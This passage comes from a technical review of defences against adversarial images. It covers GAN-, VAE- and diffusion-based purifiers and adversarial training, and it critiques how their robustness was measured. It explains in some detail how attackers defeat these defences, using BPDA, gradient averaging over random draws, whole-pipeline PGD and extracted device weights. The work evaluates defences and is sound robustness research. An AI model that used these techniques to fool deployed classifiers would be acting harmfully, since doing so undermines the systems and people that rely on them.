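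The first attack looks for an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the clean image x, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The gradient has to pass through the generator only once. The attack found a misclassified generated image every time, with an average change about 1.46 times as large as that needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return each of these images unchanged, so Defense-GAN with a perfect search would have a robust accuracy of zero against this attack.

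The attack failed because the real search is imperfect and happened to move the images away from the exact output that the attacker had chosen. The principle behind the search did not protect the system.

The second attack runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces its gradient on the backward pass. Since a denoiser's output should look like its input, the attacker treats the two as equal and uses v, the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, as the gradient for the image. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors tend to matter less than the general direction.

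BPDA cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, with a distance bound of about 0.005. The bound looks small because the paper divides the Euclidean length of the change by the number of pixels. Multiplying by 784 gives a length of about 4, or 36 brightness levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. This is a larger change than MagNet or APE-GAN withstood on digits.

The remaining 55% does not prove robustness, because a better approximation of the search might lower it further. BPDA is least accurate when the denoiser changes the image a lot. It would fail completely in the two-pixel example, because v has the signs of the classifier's own weights and leaves out the averaging.

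The same substitution worked well on photographs against PixelDefend, which uses a different generative model to move an image towards a more probable one nearby. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to 9%. They also reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' image transformations, and could bypass JPEG compression.

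BPDA also matters for VQUNet because the method for training its encoder through the codebooks is the simplest form of BPDA. An attacker could reuse this method unchanged, but the published tests of VQUNet did not include such an attack.

### He and Singhal's test of their own defence

He and Singhal tested the high-frequency-loss VAE (HFL-VAE) against an attacker who knows the whole defence, which many designers of denoisers never do. They ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW on HFL-VAE, Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN. All three were less accurate than under the classifier-only attacks. HFL-VAE with voting was still the most accurate, by about 10 points on Fashion-MNIST and an average of 5 on CIFAR-10.

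He and Singhal give those margins in their conclusion. In their results section, they claim a 10-point lead on both datasets, but only for FGSM and CW. If both statements are right and the CIFAR-10 average covers all four attacks, the leads under BIM and PGD must average about zero. They plotted the accuracies without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell whether a 10-point lead means 60% against 50% or 15% against 5%.

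The three systems did not face the same kind of attack:

| Defence | What the attacker changed | Network used to compute the change |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | The latent vector z | Generator and classifier |
| Defense-VAE | The image | VAE and its retrained classifier |
| HFL-VAE with voting | The image | VAE and one of the twelve voters |

In real use, an attacker can give Defense-GAN only an image, and the defence searches for the latent vector z itself. Attacking z directly skips this search, which had hindered the first attack by Athalye and colleagues. Limiting the change to z also does not limit the change to any pixel, because a deep generator may turn a small step in z into a large change in the image. The resulting accuracy describes the generator and classifier, but it is little guide to Defense-GAN's accuracy under a given pixel budget, which it could easily underestimate.

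For the voting system the attack was probably too weak. Each perturbation came from the VAE joined to a single voter, and He and Singhal then gave images made with different voters to the complete defence. Voting is designed to blunt perturbations that fit a single voter, but an attacker who knows all twelve has no reason to aim at only one. The obvious alternative is to add up the losses,

L(h₁(g(x)), y) + … + L(h₁₂(g(x)), y)

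and look for a change that raises the sum. The voters share one reconstruction, so damage to it is likely to affect many of them together. Carlini and Wagner had used a sum of this kind against MagNet four years earlier, and with 32 networks they had no access to the defender's own weights. The majority vote blocks the gradient only if the attacker insists on differentiating the vote itself. *Obfuscated Gradients* adds, from earlier work, that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

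Of the three, only Defense-VAE faced a direct attack on the exact system being tested. A lead of 5 or 10 points over Defense-VAE could come entirely from the weaker attack on the voters. He and Singhal credit the voting for much of their lead over Defense-GAN, but that comparison is even less reliable because the attacks differed.

### A comparison with numbers from 2026

In *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026) provide the figures that He and Singhal left out. They tested three VAE defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, under PGD with ε = 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of 2/255. Without a defence, ResNet-18 scored 94.40% on clean images and 0.03% under attack.

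| Test | Defense-VAE | AdMVAE | DSVDD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.47% | 86.33% | 79.47% |
| Classifier-only attack | 65.92% | 76.25% | 79.34% |
| Whole-pipeline attack | 0.71% | 37.66% | 30.28% |

Defense-VAE's apparent robustness depended almost entirely on the attacker not knowing about the denoiser, and it is the clearest example of this in the literature. The classifier-only attack lowers its accuracy by 1.55 points from the clean figure. PGD with the same budget and number of steps, but with a gradient that passes through the VAE, lowers its accuracy to 0.71%.

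AdMVAE (Yin, Zhang and Zuo, 2022) combines a VAE with a GAN and a memory of features from clean images. It hides random parts of the incoming image, encodes the rest and replaces the result with the closest stored feature before decoding. It also uses spherical sampling, which adds noise at a set distance from the centre of the latent space. Of the three, only AdMVAE keeps much accuracy under the whole-pipeline attack.

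DSVDD-VAE is Matsumura and colleagues' own system. It combines a VAE denoiser with an alarm that uses deep support vector data description (DSVDD), a method for detecting unusual data. Before training, the designers place ten fixed centres in the latent space, one per image class. Training on clean images then pulls each latent vector z towards the centre of its class:

loss = squared pixel error + 0.00001 · KL + 0.1 · ‖z − c‖²

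where c is the centre of the correct class. For a new image, the system computes an anomaly score from the distance to the nearest centre and the reconstruction error:

s(x) = min over k ‖z − cₖ‖² + 0.1 · ‖x − x̂‖²

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image as an attack.

### What the 30.28% consists of

Matsumura and colleagues count a defence as successful if the classifier gives the right label or the alarm flags the image. The next table shows these two outcomes separately for DSVDD-VAE, at thresholds set to the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scores for clean training images. For attacked images, "correct" excludes any that the alarm flagged.

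| Images | Correct, 90th | Flagged, 90th | Correct, 99th | Flagged, 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.47% | 9.19% | 79.47% | 0.97% |
| Classifier-only attack | 68.26% | 11.08% | 72.83% | 1.14% |
| Whole-pipeline attack | 0.18% | 30.10% | 0.20% | 19.93% |
| "Adaptive" attack | 38.35% | 16.02% | 38.86% | 11.26% |

Only 0.18 points of the 30.28% are correct classifications. DSVDD-VAE fails as completely as Defense-VAE as a denoiser, and its reported lead of about 30 points comes entirely from the alarm. The paper's discussion gives the total as 25.59%, which conflicts with its table.

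At the lower threshold, the alarm also flags 9.19% of clean images. Clean accuracy is 79.47% at both thresholds, so it apparently doesn't deduct these false alarms, and a system that rejected every flagged image would label fewer clean images correctly. The stricter threshold looks better because it still catches about a fifth of the whole-pipeline attacks and flags less than 1% of clean images. The other four-fifths of the attacks get through, and the classifier mislabels almost all of them.

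Detection also inflates the result for the classifier-only attack. The detector flags 11.08% of the attacked images, hardly more than the 9.19% of clean images it flags, yet every flagged attack image counts as a success for the defence. With the stricter threshold, the total falls from 79.34% to 73.97%, below AdMVAE's 76.25%.

### An "adaptive" attack that helped the defender

The result in the last row of the table looks suspicious. For this attack, Matsumura and colleagues gave the attacker a second goal of lowering the anomaly score to avoid the alarm. The defence succeeded on 54.37% of images, compared with 30.28% when the attacker ignored the alarm.

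An attacker who knows about the alarm can ignore it, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as much damage as the standard one. The adaptive attack they ran did less, so it was not the best. They varied the weight h on its second goal, avoiding the alarm, from 0 to 10, and it did the most damage at h = 0, where it is the same as the standard attack. They conclude that the alarm forces a trade-off on the attacker, because fooling the classifier means moving away from the class centre, while avoiding the alarm means staying close to one.

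That conclusion goes too far, because the anomaly score measures the distance to the *nearest* centre, whichever class it belongs to. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat all the way to the dog centre, that part of the score is as low as it can be and the classifier will probably label the picture "dog", so the same change serves both goals. Matsumura and colleagues say that the classes lie close together in their latent space, so a small change can move an image into a neighbouring class without raising its score much.

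Their penalty probably made the attack weaker because it never stops pulling. In the attack on MagNet, the detector's part of the loss was

max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

which falls to zero as soon as the score D drops below the threshold τ. From then on, the attack can put all its effort into the classifier. Carlini and Wagner also searched for suitable weights for each image. The 2026 attack keeps lowering the score of images that have already passed the alarm, which may well drag them back towards the centre of their correct class.

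Even without a better loss, an attacker can run both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring defences by the most damaging attack for each image. On that measure DSVDD-VAE would score no more than 30.28%, and probably less, since the standard attack was not designed to avoid the alarm.

### Does random sampling protect?

VAE defences draw their latent vectors at random, HFL-VAE also picks its voters at random, and AdMVAE hides random parts of the image. The hope is that an attacker can't prepare for a draw that hasn't happened yet. A random defence certainly makes the gradient noisy, but an attacker can remove much of that noise by averaging:

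average gradient = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ L(h(gᵣ(x)), y), over K random draws r

Averaging the gradient over many random draws is called expectation over transformation. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is +1 and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the right sign only 63% of the time, while the average of 10 draws gives it 85% of the time and the average of 100 almost always. The randomness means the attack needs more computation, but it doesn't make the defence any more robust.

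Athalye and colleagues broke two random defences in this way. One switches off randomly chosen units inside the classifier. With 10 draws per step, they cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 8/255. The other defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers had tested attacks on a small set of fixed patterns and called attacking many more patterns "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tested left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging over the random patterns, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

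Randomness could give real protection if no single small change to an image fooled the classifier on most random draws. The test is whether an attack averaged over many draws still fails. Even then, systems that accept repeated attempts are a risk. If the defence labels an attacked image correctly 60% of the time, an attacker who submits it five times has a 92% chance of at least one error.

The 2026 results give little support for ordinary VAE sampling as a defence. Matsumura and colleagues also built DSVDD-CAE, a version of their system with a deterministic autoencoder. Its total under the whole-pipeline attack was 11.86%, compared with 30.28% for the VAE version. They suggest that the VAE's random latent vectors disrupted the attacker's gradients, but the share of correct labels was 0.18% with randomness and 0.25% without it. The VAE version's total was higher only because its alarm flagged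 more images. Defense-VAE, which also uses random sampling, scored 0.71%.

AdMVAE's 37.66% is harder to judge because random masking and spherical sampling make its gradient noisy. Its memory also selects a single stored feature, which can make the gradient nearly useless. Matsumura and colleagues describe spherical sampling as a way to make accurate gradients hard to compute. They do not mention averaging over draws or replacing the memory's gradient in the backward pass, the two remedies that *Obfuscated Gradients* offers for these obstacles. Until someone tries them, 37.66% is only an upper bound on AdMVAE's accuracy under this attack budget.

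Researchers often look for five warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradient:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images
- random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not help the attacker

The original tests of Defense-GAN showed the second and third signs. The absence of all five signs is less informative. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into a network and argued that the five signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients. Such a defence could show none of them and still fail against an attack designed for it.

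### Defense-CycleGAN remains untested

This literature contains no test of Defense-CycleGAN against attacks computed through the denoiser and the classifier together. The 2022 and 2024 comparisons used attacks on the classifiers alone, so the defence's accuracy against an attacker who knows its generators is unknown.

Defense-CycleGAN's design gives little reason to expect a good result. Both generators are differentiable U-Nets, and chaining them adds far less depth than the 200 search steps that made Defense-GAN awkward to attack. The two most similar denoisers to have faced such a test are APE-GAN, which is also GAN-based, and the U-Net of Liao and colleagues, and both fell to 0% accuracy on photographs. Defense-CycleGAN also has random voters, which an attacker would have to include in the loss. A fair test would compute the gradient through both generators and all the voters together,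 at a stated pixel budget.

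## Cost and robustness beside diffusion purification and adversarial training

Diffusion purification and adversarial training both keep far more accuracy than Defense-VAE when the attacker knows everything about the defence. Like Defense-VAE, diffusion purification cleans the image before classification, but it does so in many small steps instead of one pass. Adversarial training strengthens the classifier itself and needs no denoiser.

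### The two alternatives

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process. It adds random noise n to the incoming image x,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. For CIFAR-10, α works out at about 0.9, and the removal takes 100 steps. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the model, as is usual, the added noise has a spread of about 40 brightness levels, five times the largest change allowed at ε = 8/255. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. Too much noise also hides the object, however, and the model may then rebuild a different one.

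Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed alongside PGD, attacks the classifier h throughout its training. For each batch of images, the training program looks for perturbations δ that raise the current classifier's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

min over weights: E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ), y)]

Adversarial training has to compute new perturbations repeatedly because the classifier keeps changing. Li and Ji could compute theirs once because the classifier they attacked stayed fixed. The finished adversarially trained system has no denoiser, so an attack on the classifier targets the whole defence.

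### Scores under AutoAttack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands all four. RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts, to keep out defences that merely make gradients useless to an attacker.

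*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 53.44%. The best model, a very large Wide-ResNet, reached 75.28% and labelled 93.6% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, where the models scored on average 7.59 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

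A classifier can score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a model trained with a faster form of adversarial training scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

Adversarial training protects less well against types of attack not used in training. Nie and colleagues reprint results for a ResNet-50 trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It scored 49.0% under AutoAttack with that limit, 19.2% when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels to new positions.

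### How DiffPure's score fell

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, over five points above the best comparable adversarially trained classifier that used no extra data. Their attack computed gradients through the whole pipeline, but only approximately. Exact backpropagation normally stores the network's intermediate results for all 100 denoising steps, which takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy is limited by that of the numerical solver.

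Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the 100 steps with a few larger ones when computing the gradient, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted in memory. They ran PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same kind of attack used the adjoint method.

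Exact gradients became practical with checkpointing, which saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes about twice as long, but graphics memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing after judging the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) then reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75% under APGD and 41.76% under PGD. These tests used 510 images, so each figure has a sampling margin of about four points.

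Du and colleagues also found an evaluation error that makes attacks look too strong. A randomised defence occasionally mislabels an image by chance. If that happens on 1% of runs, an attack that checks the label after each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of producing at least one mistake. *DiffAttack* (2023) had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, but when Du and colleagues saved its final images and averaged the classifier's output over 50 new runs of the purifier, accuracy was 61.57%. They scored their own attack in the same way, so chance mistakes don't explain their lower result.

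Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy. Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a purifier with 1,500 random steps from a published 54.90% to 6.08%, after replacing its activation function with a smooth one that suited their gradients. Lee and Kim reduced that of DISCO, a denoiser that does not use diffusion, from 47.18% to zero. Both defences had scored higher earlier because they were tested with BPDA, which skips the denoiser's own gradient.

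Diffusion doesn't remove every kind of perturbation either. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack that uses low-frequency patterns. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel at ε, so this result isn't directly comparable with the scores at 8/255.

### Which figures are comparable

Lee and Kim compared adversarial training with diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, using Wide-ResNet classifiers of the same depth and width and a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. Their own purifier repeats the noising and denoising eight times.

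| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so defences should be compared by the lower of their two robust scores, from AutoAttack and from PGD with averaging. By that measure, adversarial training leads DiffPure by over 16 points and the improved purifier by more than 7, although diffusion looks at least as good under AutoAttack alone. PGD with averaging is more effective than AutoAttack against the random purifiers, but less effective against the fixed classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences.

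Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training doesn't necessarily help. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but their attack used adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found the opposite. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% on its own and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier.

The next table adds the VAE scores from Matsumura and colleagues. Every attacker in it knows the whole defence and has a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the classifiers and attack strengths differ.

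| Defence | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best RobustBench model | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| DiffPure, averaged over 50 runs | 93.33% | 42.75% | APGD, 100 steps, 20 draws each |
| AdMVAE | 86.33% | 37.66% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Defense-VAE | 67.47% | 0.71% | PGD, 20 steps |

Defense-VAE is clearly the least robust, because it failed under the weakest kind of attack in the table and a stronger one could only lower its score. The figures don't show whether AdMVAE or DiffPure is more robust, because the attack on AdMVAE had fewer steps and apparently no averaging over random draws. The table leaves out DSVDD-VAE, whose reported score comes almost entirely from alarms.

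Nie and colleagues also compared VAE, GAN and diffusion denoisers on celebrity faces, using classifiers that detected whether a person wore glasses or was smiling. The attacker used BPDA, averaged over random draws, with ε = 16/255. The VAE and the GAN were large general-purpose image generators that had not been trained as defences. The latent searches took 500 steps.

| Denoiser | Glasses, clean | Glasses, attacked | Smiling, attacked |
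|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GAN with latent search | 97.76% | 10.80% | 3.41% |
| GAN with encoder, then search | 99.37% | 26.37% | 0.78% |
| GAN with encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% | 40.40% |
| Diffusion | 93.77% | 90.63% | 59.12% |

The denoisers that best preserved clean accuracy were the easiest to attack, presumably because they also reproduced the perturbation most closely. The test probably exaggerates diffusion's lead, though, because BPDA works badly against denoisers that change the image a lot. On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA but only 41.76% with exact gradients. A stronger attack could not lower the VAE's score, which was already zero.

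### Computing cost per image

Adversarial training requires more computation during training, but none when a given network classifies an image. With a ten-step attack, each training update needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The most robust models are also slow because they are very large.

The denoisers do their extra work on every image that arrives:

| Defence | Extra work per image | Published time per image |
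|---|---|---|
| Defense-VAE | One pass through a small network | 0.009 seconds, in a batch of 1,000 |
| Defense-GAN | 2,000 search updates | 0.44 seconds, in a batch of 1,000 |
| DiffPure | 100 denoising steps | 10.56 seconds, one image alone |

Only the Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN times come from the same test, on greyscale images of clothing. DiffPure's time is for a single CIFAR-10 image and includes classification. The other two methods processed images in batches, which uses a graphics card more efficiently, so the table overstates how much slower DiffPure is. Comparing DiffPure with the classifier alone is fairer. The classifier took 0.055 seconds in the DiffPure test, and adding DiffPure made classification about 190 times slower. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure unsuitable for real-time use.

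The more robust version needs even more computation. Lee and Kim's purifier takes 470 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and they combine ten runs for each prediction. At DiffPure's rate of about a tenth of a second per step, the resulting 4,700 steps would take roughly eight minutes for one small image, unless the runs shared a batch.

### The case for autoencoders on small devices

Matsumura and colleagues accept that diffusion models clean images better than autoencoders, but argue that autoencoders need so much less computation that they can run on devices with limited resources. They give no running times, but their layer tables support the claim. By calculation, DSVDD-VAE needs about 10 million multiplications per image and the ResNet-18 classifier that follows it needs about 555 million, so the denoiser adds roughly 2% to the arithmetic.

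This is a strong argument against diffusion on a small device, but a weak one against adversarial training, which adds no denoiser. Matsumura and colleagues object that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and fails against unknown attacks, but that computation happens on the developer's computers, not on the device. Their own system also needs a new classifier, trained from scratch on reconstructions, so it can't simply be added to an existing one. The objection about unknown attacks is stronger, although Defense-VAE had the same weakness when Li and Ji left the CW attack out of its training.

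Running the denoiser on a phone or camera also creates a security problem, because anyone who owns the device has a copy of the network and may be able to extract its weights. An attacker with the weights can then attack the whole pipeline. Keeping the weights secret may not be enough, since Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet by training their own autoencoders.

A denoiser that takes little compute to run also takes little compute to attack. A 20-step PGD attack needs only 20 forward and backward passes through Defense-VAE and its classifier, and Matsumura and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer with an ordinary 8-gigabyte graphics card. An attack on DiffPure with 100 steps and 20 draws per step requires 200,000 denoising steps for each image. According to Du and colleagues, such attacks can take several days. This delay is poor protection because the defender has to purify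 every image, while the attacker spends compute only on the images worth attacking.

Two simpler cleaning methods, JPEG compression and added random noise, need very little compute, but they also lost most of their benefit once the attacker knew about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both as defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. JPEG compression gave 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who ignored it and 8.3% against one who took it into account. Adding random noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%. These figures come from a different task and don't indicate how either method would score on CIFAR-10.

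A denoiser that needs little computation is useful when the attacker doesn't know about it, for example when someone reuses images made to fool a public classifier. Under such an attack at 8/255, AdMVAE and Defense-VAE kept most of their clean accuracy. DiffPure scored 89.58% in a similar test with a different classifier and AutoAttack. But AdMVAE lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 8 points and Defense-VAE by 27, so a device that is rarely attacked could make more mistakes with either denoiser than without one.
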